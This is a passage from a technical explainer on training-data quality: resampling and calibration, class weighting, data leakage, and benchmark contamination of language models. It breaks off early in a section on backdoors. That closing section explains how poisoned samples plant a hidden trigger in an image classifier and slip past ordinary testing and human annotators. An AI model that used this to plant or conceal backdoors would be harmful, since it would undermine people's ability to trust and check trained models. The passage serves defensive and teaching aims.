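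A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 8% of patients given a risk of 8% have the disease. One measure is the calibration intercept, the amount to add to the model's predicted log-odds to make its predictions right on average. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative one means that the model overestimates risk. For a balanced training set and a true prevalence of π, the odds correction predicts an intercept of ln(π/(1 − π)), which is −4.6 at a prevalence of 1%.

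Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and prevalence, with 2,000 simulated training sets for each. Without resampling, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, they were −4.5 or lower at a prevalence of 1%, and −2.1 or lower at 10%. The formula gives −2.2 at 10%. Adjusting the models' own intercepts on the original data returned nearly all the medians to between −0.07 and 0.03.

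Data from real patients give similar figures. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published risk models on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the classes. They tested every model on data with the original class proportions. The table compares some of their intercepts with the values the formula predicts.

| Outcome | Model | Share of cases | Intercept without resampling | Intercept after undersampling | Predicted by the formula |
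|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women | Logistic regression | 34.9% | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.62 |
| Raised ketones | Logistic regression | 21.6% | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.29 |
| Self-reported diabetes | Neural network | 13.9% | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.82 |
| Coronary artery disease | Logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | Gradient boosting | 4.6% | −0.05 | −3.16 | −3.03 |
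| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | XGBoost | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.18 |

Most of the miscalibration after undersampling comes from a predictable change in the base rate, so a team can correct it. The effect of random oversampling is less predictable. For death within 48 hours, it gave an intercept of −0.91 rather than −3.03. A likely reason is that gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, can fit the copied patients closely without changing its predictions for everyone else. Applying the full correction to this model would make its predicted odds about eight times too low. A team should therefore measure calibration on data with natural proportions before and after any correction.

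One of the baselines also looks wrong. For cardiovascular death, which affected about 3% of patients, the model without resampling had an intercept of −3.30, similar to that of a model trained on balanced data. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.201. Predicting a 3% risk for every patient would have given a better score, about 0.03. This may be because the original model already gave extra weight to the deaths. The comparison for this data set is probably weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

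### Whether resampling helps a model rank cases

Resampling could still be worthwhile if it helps the model tell positive cases from negative ones, because a team can correct the probabilities afterwards. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The odds correction does not affect the AUC, because it keeps the cases in the same order.

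Early evidence slightly favoured SMOTE. Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE combined with undersampling against undersampling alone, using C4.5, a decision-tree program from the early 1990s. On the eight data sets for which they reported results, the best SMOTE setting raised the AUC by between 0.001 and 0.008. They usually tried several SMOTE settings and highlighted the best, which biases the comparison towards SMOTE. These results are mainly of historical interest, since stronger learners for tabular data have replaced C4.5.

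In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) ran a much larger comparison, with 73 data sets, seven learning algorithms and five oversampling methods. They split each data set into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and repeated every experiment seven times. Oversampling improved the AUC of a simple neural network, a support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and two boosting methods, AdaBoost and LightGBM. It gave no clear improvement for two other boosting methods, XGBoost and CatBoost, and CatBoost without oversampling had the best average AUC.

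They also found a reason earlier studies had been more positive about oversampling. When they chose the settings that did best on the test data, as some earlier work had done, all four SMOTE-like methods improved considerably on the models without oversampling. Oversampling adds settings to tune, so choosing by test results gives it more chances to score well by luck.

The benefit depends on the learner in simulations as well. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) tested six algorithms with four corrections and a control in 18 scenarios. At a prevalence of 2%, every correction improved the AUC of random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) and SVMs, but worsened that of XGBoost. Two algorithms with a correction built in, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, ranked patients less well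 than logistic regression on uncorrected data.

On average, however, no corrected model was better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. Carriero and colleagues then adjusted each model's intercept, which removed the average overestimation but could not fix predictions that were too extreme or too cautious. After that adjustment, a few corrected SVMs and random forests were slightly better calibrated than their uncorrected versions.

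In Andersen and colleagues' real clinical data, the median change in AUC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The change for undersampling could have been due to chance. They also tried TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to handle tables, on the data about raised ketones. Its AUC was 0.78 both without resampling and with undersampling, 0.77 with SMOTE and 0.75 with random oversampling.

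Undersampling clearly helped only once, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million intensive-care measurements. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, while the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The original forest's probabilities were far too extreme, which suggests overfitting, and undersampling reduced that problem. A forest with simpler trees might have improved as much without discarding any data, but the study did not test one.

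Resampling does better in some medical studies. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, found that resampling improved most measures for several algorithms, but the models then predicted too many positives. Andersen and colleagues point out that Welvaars and colleagues tested only resampling to equal class sizes. A milder change, such as one positive case for every four negative ones, might distort the probabilities less and still affect what the model learns.

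All these comparisons used tabular data with two classes. They are good evidence against resampling a patient database by default, but much weaker evidence about a network that sorts photographs into 43 types of road sign.

### Weighting in deep networks

A team can also leave the data unchanged and give rare cases more weight in the loss. If each tumour scan has a weight of 99 and each healthy scan a weight of 1, the two classes contribute equally to the total. This has the same effect on the total loss as using 99 copies of each tumour scan, so it changes the base rate in the same way and requires the same odds correction.

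Class weights may have almost no effect in deep networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), by Byrd and Lipton, reports experiments with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 on several kinds of network and data. The effect of weighting was large early in training but faded as training continued, and for most of the ratios the weighted networks eventually behaved like unweighted ones.

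Much of this happens because a large network can often fit every training sample. Suppose it gives the right answer for each scan with a probability of 0.9999. The loss on one scan is then about 0.0001, and a weight of 99 raises it to only about 0.01. With almost no error left on either class, the weights have little effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally by analysing which solutions gradient descent favours when a model can separate the classes perfectly.

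In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values in the network, restored some of the effect of class weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The effect of a 99:1 weight therefore depends on an apparently unrelated setting, and nobody can say in advance how strong the penalty must be for the weight to have its intended effect.

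*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments, using simple artificial data and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with some classes made rarer. Its conclusions agree with the original ones. A log entry that the team weighted the classes is therefore poor evidence, in an assurance case, that the model treats the rare class any differently. The team should also train an unweighted version and compare how the two perform on that class.

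### Choosing a method by what the model is for

Many models are used to make decisions, such as whether to refer a patient. If the model is calibrated, the team can set the threshold according to the harm done by each kind of mistake. When a missed case is m times as harmful as a false alarm, the best rule is to refer every patient whose predicted probability is above 1/(1 + m). For m = 99, the threshold is 1%.

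A model trained on balanced data with a threshold of 50% makes the same decisions as a model trained on the original data with a threshold equal to the prevalence, provided the odds correction holds. At a prevalence of 1%, balancing the classes and keeping the 50% threshold therefore treats a missed tumour as 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Doctors may well disagree. If they think a missed tumour is 20 times as harmful, the right threshold for the model trained on the original data is about 4.8%, and a team that balanced its data without considering these harms will refer too many healthy people.

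Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared the two routes on data from 3,369 women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of them malignant. They trained the models on four-fifths of the women and tested them on the rest. With uncorrected data and a threshold of 50%, logistic regression found 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the other women. They then either lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, or resampled the data and kept the threshold at 50%. All of these models found between 69% and 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared between 74% and 78% of the other women, while the AUC hardly changed.

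A clinic that refers women with a cancer risk of at least 30% accepts up to 2.3 unnecessary referrals for each cancer it finds. When the researchers treated the resampled models' outputs as real risks and weighed referrals in this way, using those models at thresholds of 30% or more did more harm than referring nobody.

The choice of threshold also explains much of the support for oversampling. Elor and Averbuch-Elor also compared F1 scores, which depend on the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 50%, oversampling considerably improved all seven algorithms, and plain copying did about as well as SMOTE. When they tuned the threshold on separate data, oversampling helped only the neural network and the SVM, and their SVM had no threshold to tune because it gave no probabilities.

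Some older evidence favours resampling. Chawla and colleagues found that SMOTE with undersampling did better than all 17 thresholds they tried on one dataset of speech sounds. But they again used C4.5, which builds a single decision tree. Such a tree gives the same probability to every sample in the same leaf, so moving the threshold has only coarse effects.

| What the team needs | Reasonable approach | Place for resampling |
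|---|---|---|
| A ranking, such as the order in which a radiologist reads scans | Try several learners and compare their AUC | Worth testing, especially with weaker learners |
| A probability to tell a doctor or patient | Train on natural proportions and check calibration | Only with a correction that the team has checked on fresh data |
| A decision with known costs for each mistake | Calculate the threshold from the costs | Usually unnecessary if the model outputs calibrated probabilities |

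For each of these aims, the team should report results by class as well as overall. The share of tumours found and the share of healthy scans cleared do not depend on how common tumours are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If a model finds 90% of tumours and clears 90% of healthy scans, 90% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test set, but only 8.3% are correct when 1% of scans show tumours. The team should therefore keep the natural proportions in the verification data or weight the results to match them. It should resample only the training set, after separating the test data.

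Collecting more rare cases is usually the best remedy when feasible, because new tumour scans add tumours that are not already in the data. Like copies of existing scans, new scans change the class proportions, so the model's predicted probabilities may still need correcting. If the new scans all come from one new scanner, the model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the tumours.

The York survey calls for data that are Balanced and recommends oversampling and undersampling, among other methods. The clinical evidence suggests a weaker requirement, that each class have enough different samples to train and test the model on that class. Making the classes equal in size is often a bad choice when the model needs to produce calibrated probabilities.

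### Rare groups within a class

A data set can have classes of equal size and still contain very few people over 40. Ashmore and colleagues call this feature imbalance and treat class imbalance as a special case of it. They say it is common in data from volunteers. The kidney-failure model trained almost entirely on men is another example. The imbalance is easy to find by counting, but they list knowing its effect on the model (DM08) and correcting it (DM09) as unsolved problems.

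Balancing the classes does not correct an imbalance between groups of patients, such as age groups. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 scans come from patients over 40, and five of those 500 show tumours. Random oversampling would produce about 495 tumour scans of older patients, all copies of the same five. Undersampling to 100 scans per class would keep those five and about five tumour-free scans of older patients, so the model would learn about older patients from about ten scans.

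Group balancing instead gives each combination of group and class the same influence. It matters most when a feature happens to correlate with the class, as snow did in the wolf photographs. Suppose a training set has 100 wolves, 95 in snow and 5 on grass, and 100 huskies, 5 in snow and 95 on grass. The classes are already the same size, so class balancing would change nothing. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, but it gets every wolf on grass and every husky in snow wrong. Overall accuracy does not show these failures, so developers who care about such cases report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

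To balance the groups, the team weights each photograph by the number expected in its group if animal and background were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The expected number is 50 for each of the four combinations, so a wolf in snow gets a weight of 50/95, or about 0.53, and a wolf on grass gets 50/5, or 10. Under these weights, half the snowy photographs are wolves and half are huskies, so snow no longer helps predict the animal.

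Byrd and Lipton's result is a reason for caution about weighting. A large network might still use the snow to classify most photographs and memorise the ten exceptions, and once it had fitted all 200, the weights would have little further effect. Discarding photographs until each combination has five should be more reliable in this respect, because it removes the misleading examples from training. But it leaves only 20 photographs, and the network may then learn some other coincidental pattern in them. Photographing more wolves on grass avoids both problems.

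Ashmore and colleagues mention related methods for preventing unfair treatment, which relabel, reweight or resample the data, or make a feature such as age impossible to predict from the remaining data. Removing age would be a mistake in a diagnosis that depends on it. All of these methods require someone to have recorded the groups, so images labelled only "wolf" can't be balanced between snow and grass backgrounds.

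A single odds correction may also be insufficient when the data are balanced within groups. Suppose tumours occur in 1% of younger patients and 4% of older ones, and the team trains on equal numbers of patients with and without tumours in each age group. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a 1% chance of a tumour for a younger patient and 4% for an older one, and an output of 0.9 corresponds to 8.3% and 27%, respectively. The team has to correct each group's outputs using that group's prevalence.

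A team can measure how feature imbalance affects its own model by training versions of it on sets of the same size with different shares of older patients, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, and testing each version on the same scans from both age groups. This doesn't show whether the small share or the small number of older patients causes the errors. To separate the two, the team can keep the same 500 older patients and cut the younger ones from 9,500 to 500. If the errors on older patients stay the same, their share did not matter, and the team needs more older patients rather than fewer younger ones.

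Test data needs examples from rare groups as much as training data does. The 3/n rule requires 30 tumours in older patients for a bound of 10%. To collect them, the hospital would need about 60,000 scans from ordinary patients, or a separate effort to find older patients with tumours.

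## Can data leakage be detected, or must it be prevented?

A hospital that searches separately for older patients with tumours can create a new problem, because anything that shows which patients came from the search also shows who is ill. The organisers of KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest on breast cancer, did something similar. To include enough cancers among their 1,712 patients, they combined examples from different periods. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, found that a patient's identification number could then give away her diagnosis:

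| Identification number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone with cancer. On the training data, models that ignored the number usually made their first mistake within about 200 patients, while models that used it listed about 1,100 before making one. Perlich and colleagues used the number in their entry, which beat the next-best entry by a wide margin. The number would be useless in a clinic, because nothing there links it to a new patient's health.

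In *Leakage in Data Mining*, Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is whatever the model predicts, here the diagnosis. Whether information is legitimate depends on what the system will have available when it makes a prediction. An ordinary held-out test can't show whether this condition is met. The contest's test set came from the same collection as the training set, so the numbers predicted the diagnosis there too.

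### Useless models and inflated scores

The definition covers several mistakes. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide for people who check data sets, lists eight. The table groups the main ones by their consequences.

| Kind of leakage | Example | Effect on the model in use | Effect on the measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate feature | A patient number that reveals the diagnosis | The model may be useless, because it depends on something that will be missing or meaningless | Often far too high |
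| Overlap between training and test data | The same scan in both | Usually small | Too high, most of all for models that memorise |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | An average brightness calculated from training and test images together | Usually very small | Tiny for simple steps, large for some that use the labels |
| Choosing models on the test set | Testing ten models and reporting the best score | The chosen model works as well as it ever did, though another may be better | Too high, especially on small test sets |
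| A split that ignores time or groups | X-rays of one patient in both training and test data | The model may do much worse on new patients or next year's data | Answers a different question from the one that matters |

The team must rebuild the model only if the leakage comes from an illegitimate feature. In the other cases the model may be usable, and the team can often get a valid score by testing it again on new, properly separated data. The false score is still dangerous, because a hospital might install a model that misses its safety requirement.

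Suppose a model is right about 80% of new scans, and 100 of the 1,000 test scans are copies of training scans. If the model has memorised the copies, it will score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%. Training on those scans has not made the model worse, but its test score is two percentage points too high.

Choosing the model with the best test score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the best score is partly luck. If ten models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 83% on 400 test images. On 10,000 images it will score about 80.6%, because luck affects scores less on a larger test set.

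Grouped data is harder to split correctly because the right split depends on the intended use. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a teaching page, gives the example of predicting heart disease from chest X-rays when some patients have several. If one patient's images are on both sides of the split, a model can score well by recognising the patient. A hospital that will use the model on new patients should keep all of each patient's images on the same side. If it will only monitor existing patients, the training set can include their earlier images.

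The page also recommends normalising the training and test data independently, which is poor advice. If the test images are all darker than the training images, separate normalisation gives both sets the same average brightness and hides the difference. The team should calculate the average on the training data and use it to normalise the test data too.

### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 audit found that leakage had undermined the results of 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running survey had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026). These counts include only known cases, so they don't show what share of research is affected, and they may have risen partly because more people were looking for leakage.

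Leakage can also distort meta-analyses. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, cites a 2025 review of psychiatric brain imaging by van de Mortel and van Wingen, who found that practices that permit leakage were common enough to affect the conclusions of meta-analyses.

### How much each mistake adds

Roth measured several kinds of leakage on the same 2,047 public data sets. All were tables with two classes to predict, and half had fewer than about 1,900 rows. For each data set he ran two versions of five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four. One version followed the rules and the other broke one of them. Both used the same folds and random seed, so the difference in AUC measures the effect of the broken rule.

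| Rule broken | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting a scaler on all the data | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing the features on all the data | −0.007 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Replacing each category by its average outcome over all the data | +0.021 |
| Testing ten configurations and keeping the best | +0.040 |

Fitting a scaler before the split, which textbooks warn against, made no measurable difference here. With 1,900 rows, a feature's average hardly changes when the test rows are included. Roth puts the effect of all such steps below 0.005, although his result for three steps in a row falls outside that limit, in the harmless direction.

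Replacing each category with its average outcome is different because it uses the labels. If only one patient comes from a certain village, the village's average outcome is that patient's diagnosis. If the averages are calculated on all the data and that patient is in the test set, the feature gives the model the diagnosis it is supposed to predict.

The 0.040 for keeping the best of ten configurations probably overstates the inflation, because the comparison version picked one configuration at random. A careful developer would have chosen by cross-validation within the training data and usually ended up with a better model than a random pick, so part of the 0.040 is a real improvement from choosing a better model.

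Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the effect at the typical size. He measures luck by the gain from training the same model with ten random seeds and reporting the best result. That gain is 0.045 in one of his experiments, but in another it is 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. If 0.016 is right, luck explains about 40% of the 0.040 effect. On data sets with 100,000 rows, the effect was still 0.035, and Roth attributes nearly all of that to real differences between models.

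Varma and Simon (2006) avoided this difficulty by assigning labels at random to 40 samples, so that every model's true error rate was known to be 50%. When they used the same cross-validation to tune the model and to estimate its error, the estimate was between 37.8% and 41.7%, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026). Nested cross-validation, which tunes the model within each training set and measures its error on the data held out from that set, reduced the bias to at most four percentage points.

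### Oversampling before the split

Balancing the classes before separating the test data causes some of the largest errors. Suppose a hospital copies its 100 tumour scans until each appears about 99 times, then sets aside a random fifth of the images for testing. Almost every tumour scan in the test set will have copies in the training set, so the test shows little about how the model handles a new tumour. SMOTE's synthetic samples cause a similar problem, because a synthetic sample in the training set may lie on the line between a test scan and its neighbour.

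In Roth's experiments, oversampling raised the AUC by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000. On 777 imbalanced data sets, SMOTE and plain copying had nearly the same effect. His paper is inconsistent about whether the copies ended up in both the training and test data. They almost certainly did, because the clinical comparisons of class balancing found that oversampling only the training data hardly changed the AUC.

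The harm from duplicates depends on the learning algorithm. When Roth copied test rows into the training data, test scores rose most for decision trees and least for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. A full-grown tree can memorise individual rows, whereas naive Bayes stores only a few averages for each class.

### How far to trust these figures

Roth's main effects held up on the half of the data sets he had set aside at the start, and he also reports predictions that failed. But he worked alone, develops a software package for preventing leakage, and had not released the raw results when he published. He discloses that a large language model, Claude, was a principal tool for the writing, analysis and implementation. The inconsistencies above are reason enough to wait for an independent replication before relying on the exact numbers.

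His data also leave out much of what matters for safety. He tested no images or text, and only one data set had groups. To test the effect of time, he compared random folds with training on the past and testing on the future. On 14 data sets with genuine dates, random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but they scored higher in only eight of the sets. For card fraud, the difference was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on the full set.

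The ranking differs in brain imaging, where Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested five forms of leakage on connectivity data. According to Korkmaz, repeated subjects and feature selection before the split could substantially inflate performance. Roth adds that the severity depended on the size of the data set.

The results on feature selection are compatible, because brain and gene data have many features and few people. Suppose a study has 20 patients, ten of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no gene measurements that are pure noise. Each gene has about a 0.13% chance of matching the diagnosis in at least 17 patients, so about 13 genes will do so. If the team picks those 13 using all 20 patients and then separates a test set, each gene will match the diagnosis in at least 85% of test patients on average, but in only about half of new patients.

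Selecting features too early added only 0.001 to the AUC in Roth's ordinary tables. It added 0.018 in 49 tables with more than one feature for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 in some with about as many features as rows. Roth's advice to worry less about preprocessing therefore doesn't carry over to a genetic study with 50 patients.

### Looking for leaks in the data

Teams that inherit a data set cannot prevent its leaks, so they have to look for them. Perlich and colleagues presented their discovery about the patient numbers as a reminder of the value of exploratory analysis, in which the analyst examines the data exhaustively and with few preconceptions. They complained that such analysis had become something of a lost art among data-mining researchers.

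Software can test every feature automatically. Korkmaz's package bioLeak, for the R programming language, measures how well each feature predicts the outcome by itself and converts its AUC to a score from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

By default it flags any feature that scores at least 0.9, which requires an AUC of 0.95 or more (or 0.05 or less). In simulations it caught a lightly disguised copy of the answer in all 50 runs, but it caught none of the weaker leaks, such as a patient's average outcome over several visits.

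A leaky feature can score below the detection threshold and still inflate a model's measured performance. Korkmaz planted three leaky features in gene data used to predict three-year survival in ovarian cancer. The data covered 2,015 samples from 14 studies. The strongest leaky feature was the outcome with random noise added. It scored 0.54, equivalent to an AUC of 0.77, so the software did not flag it. Yet the three features together raised the model's AUC from 0.717 to 0.810. A second test, which considers many features jointly, distinguished the leaky data from the clean data.

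The full comparison of the ovarian models shows how easily one can overestimate the effect of leakage. The most careful model had an AUC of 0.610, which was 0.200 lower than the leaky model's. But 0.072 of that gap came from dropping a crude selection of 100 genes, which had made the careful model worse, and another 0.035 came from mixing patients from the same study across the split.

bioLeak also checks whether a model's predictions match the true labels better than they match shuffled ones. The table shows how often this test raised an alarm in simulations with 100 samples.

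| Planted leak | Alarms when the data held no genuine signal | Alarms when they did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 57% |
| Average outcome of the same patient | 85% | 93% |
| Average outcome of the same laboratory batch | 89% | 95% |
| Noisy copy of the answer | 100% | 100% |
| A future measurement | 9% | 65% |

The test works well when the legitimate features have no predictive value, but nobody would build a model from such features. When they did predict the label, the test flagged most clean data sets, and 98% of them once there were 500 samples. Korkmaz acknowledges that the test detects any association between predictions and labels. A legitimate predictor and a leak both produce one, so a larger sample or more shuffling cannot distinguish them.

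Searching for duplicates is more reliable, at least for exact copies, because matching hashes identify them. Near-duplicates require a threshold. In the ovarian data, bioLeak found 21,435 pairs of very similar samples on opposite sides of the split, even though the careful design held out one whole study at a time. Korkmaz thinks they are probably repeat measurements or the same patients in several studies. But each sample has an average of about 21 partners, all in other studies, and there were only 13 other studies, so many of the pairs must be different patients with similar tumours. Deleting them all would lose a lot of good data.

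### Looking for leaks in the code

Static analysis can detect some leaks by examining the data-processing code without running it. It tracks each variable through the program and reports a leak if one that holds both training and test rows is used to fit a scaler.

Roth reports results for two such methods. One, by Yang and colleagues (2022), was 92.9% accurate on three kinds of leak. The other, by Drobnjaković and colleagues (2024), had a precision of 93% on 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning contests. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many leaks the method missed.

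In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Yang's method into a popular code editor. Their extension marks three mistakes in a notebook and offers to correct them: training on test data, preprocessing before the split, and testing repeatedly on the same data. They did not measure its accuracy separately, and their trial involved 31 files and three volunteers.

The extension's corrections need checking. In the published example of a preprocessing fix, the code assigns the outputs of the splitting command in the wrong order, so the variable for the training labels would contain the test features. To correct repeated testing, the extension inserts a command that loads a new test set, but someone still has to collect that set.

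Static analysis can find misplaced scalers across thousands of notebooks, more than a human reviewer would have time to read. But it could not have found the breast-cancer leak, because correct code looks the same whether its input is patient numbers or blood pressures.

### Making leaks impossible to run

Modellers usually prevent leakage by separating the test data before doing anything else and learning every later step from the training data alone. The journal version of *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) calls this learn-predict separation and reserves detection for cases where the modeller did not control data collection. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a developer can put the scaler and the model into one "pipeline", which refits the scaler on the training part of every fold.

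Nothing in scikit-learn stops a developer from testing ten models on the same test set, though. Roth's workflow grammar is meant to. It consists of eight commands, and the software refuses to run them in an invalid order. A typical project has three steps:

1. The developer splits the table into training, validation and test parts. The software stores a fingerprint of each part, much like a hash.
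2. The developer fits and evaluates as many models as she likes on the training and validation parts. If she tries to fit or evaluate a model on the test part, the software recognises the fingerprint and stops with an error.
3. She assesses one final model on the test part. The software marks that part as used and rejects any further assessment, even of a different model.

The grammar also prevents a program from scaling an unsplit table. It does so before the program produces a score, so there is no inflated score to report.

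The protection covers only what the analyst does with the eight commands. If an analyst adds a column called "treated for cancer" to the patient table and then splits it, the software registers the new parts and allows training on them, because it has no information about what the column means. Roth acknowledges this gap, but he also says the grammar rejects selecting features with all the labels and then splitting. By the same logic, the grammar should fail to reject this if the analyst selects the features with other software and passes the reduced table to the split command.

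A developer can also bypass the one-assessment rule by restarting the program, which clears its memory, or by splitting the table again. If a fifth of the rows go to the test set each time, she will already have used about 80% of the new test rows for development. And she can try hundreds of settings on the validation set, where the software only counts the attempts.

Roth designed the rules to catch honest mistakes within one session, and they seem well suited to that. He has not yet shown that people who use the grammar make fewer mistakes, but he proposes an experiment to test this with about 25 people in each group. In a safety project, giving the verification data to an independent team is a stronger safeguard against using test results to choose a model, because developers cannot get access to that data by restarting a session.

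### Test questions in a language model's training text

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where people also publish test questions, often with the answers. A model's training data may therefore include the questions later used to test it. This is another overlap between training and test data, usually called benchmark contamination. A careful split does not prevent it, because the person running the test did not collect the training text. Roth says that his grammar cannot detect it either, since the leak happened before the session began.

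Developers who have the training text can search it for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Consider this question:

*A train leaves at 3 pm and travels at 60 km/h. How far has it gone by 5 pm?*

A web page might contain the same problem in other words:

*Setting off at three in the afternoon, a locomotive averages 60 km/h. What distance does it cover in two hours?*

The longest run of words shared by the test question and the page is "60 km/h", and translations share even less. A search for eight matching words in a row would miss the page, even though a model that memorised its answer would get the test question right. A search for shorter runs would find the page, along with every other page that mentions that speed.

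Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, can match the two versions. It will probably also match a question about a train at 80 km/h, which has a different answer. It is debatable whether that question counts as contamination. Practice on similar problems should be acceptable if the test measures arithmetic, but not if it measures whether the model can solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

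Code has the same problem, since programmers copy it freely between projects. Truong and colleagues cite a finding by López and colleagues that code duplicated across data sets could affect tests of open models such as CodeBERT, because the test code may have been included in an earlier stage of the model's training.

Someone who cannot see the training text has to rely on the model's answers to detect leakage. They can write new questions similar to the published ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If a model gets 90% of 200 published questions right and 80% of 200 new ones, the gap is nearly three times its standard error. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may be harder than the published ones.

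The same doubt applies to a well-known result on images. Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to make a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. Roth reads this as evidence that years of reusing the original test set had inflated the old scores, though slightly harder photographs in the new set would have had the same effect.

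Testers can reduce that doubt by writing all the questions at once and publishing a random half. If a later model does clearly better on the published half, a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap. The private half is useful only while it stays private, and questions sent to a company's online model may end up in the training text of the company's next model.

### Features that only an expert can judge

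The hardest leaks to detect involve information that is true, present in every record and recorded for good reasons. *controlling leaks*, an article from the training company Statistics.com, describes a model that learned to recognise malignant moles from photographs. Doctors had placed a ruler beside the moles they thought likely to be malignant, so the model could infer the doctor's opinion from the ruler. In another case, a model for predicting prostate cancer relied on a variable named PROSSURG, which recorded whether the patient had had prostate surgery.

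The mistake is obvious once somebody explains what PROSSURG means, but in a table with a thousand abbreviated names, perhaps only a urologist would notice it. A scan for strong predictors would probably flag the variable, but it might also flag a legitimate predictor, such as a good blood test.

The same feature can also be legitimate in one system and illegitimate in another. An order for antibiotics is fine in a model that reviews treatment already under way, but not in one meant to warn of an infection before the doctor suspects it. Software could enforce this distinction if somebody recorded when each value became known. But hospital systems sometimes overwrite old entries, so a field dated Monday may hold what the staff learned on Thursday.

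For each important feature, the team can therefore ask someone who works with the records when the value first exists, who enters it and why. The team can also ask whether the value would still exist once the model was in use. For example, if patients photograph their own moles before seeing a doctor, the pictures will not include rulers.

Removing an illegitimate feature may not stop the leak. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the breast images themselves revealed which group a patient came from. To test this, they trained a model to recognise the groups from the other 117 features, using only suspicious spots that had turned out to be harmless. The model identified the group with the lowest patient ID numbers with an AUC of 0.865, and the group with the highest with an AUC of 0.75. They concluded that every contest entry had probably benefited from the leak, including those that never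 used the ID.

The explanation could be a difference in equipment, which would be illegitimate, or it could be that the women in one group were older, and age is a real risk factor. The contest data are not enough to tell which, and no rule about when to split the data would help. A team has to find out how each group was recruited, or test the model at a hospital that supplied none of the data and examined its healthy and ill patients in the same way.

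## Can backdoors be found by inspecting the data?

The rulers beside the malignant moles got into the photographs by accident, but an attacker can put such a clue into training data on purpose. Suppose a collection of road signs contains a few dozen stop signs with a small yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit". A model learns to use whatever predicts the label, and the sticker predicts this one perfectly because no other signs have it. The model can therefore learn that the sticker means "speed limit" without changing its answers for any other sign. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, the sticker is its trigger, and the doctored pictures are poisoned samples.

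Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by poisoning 1% of the training images. The models still classified about 95% of the normal test images correctly. When the trigger was present, they gave the attacker's answer for 90% to 94% of images (the attack success rate). A team that splits its data into training and test sets after the poisoning may even get a slightly better test score, because the test set then includes poisoned samples with the attacker's labels marked as correct.

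A person inspecting a dataset of road signs can spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Many attacks avoid being detected this way by leaving the labels correct and changing only the images, often too slightly for people to notice. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels.

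### Why a detector might succeed

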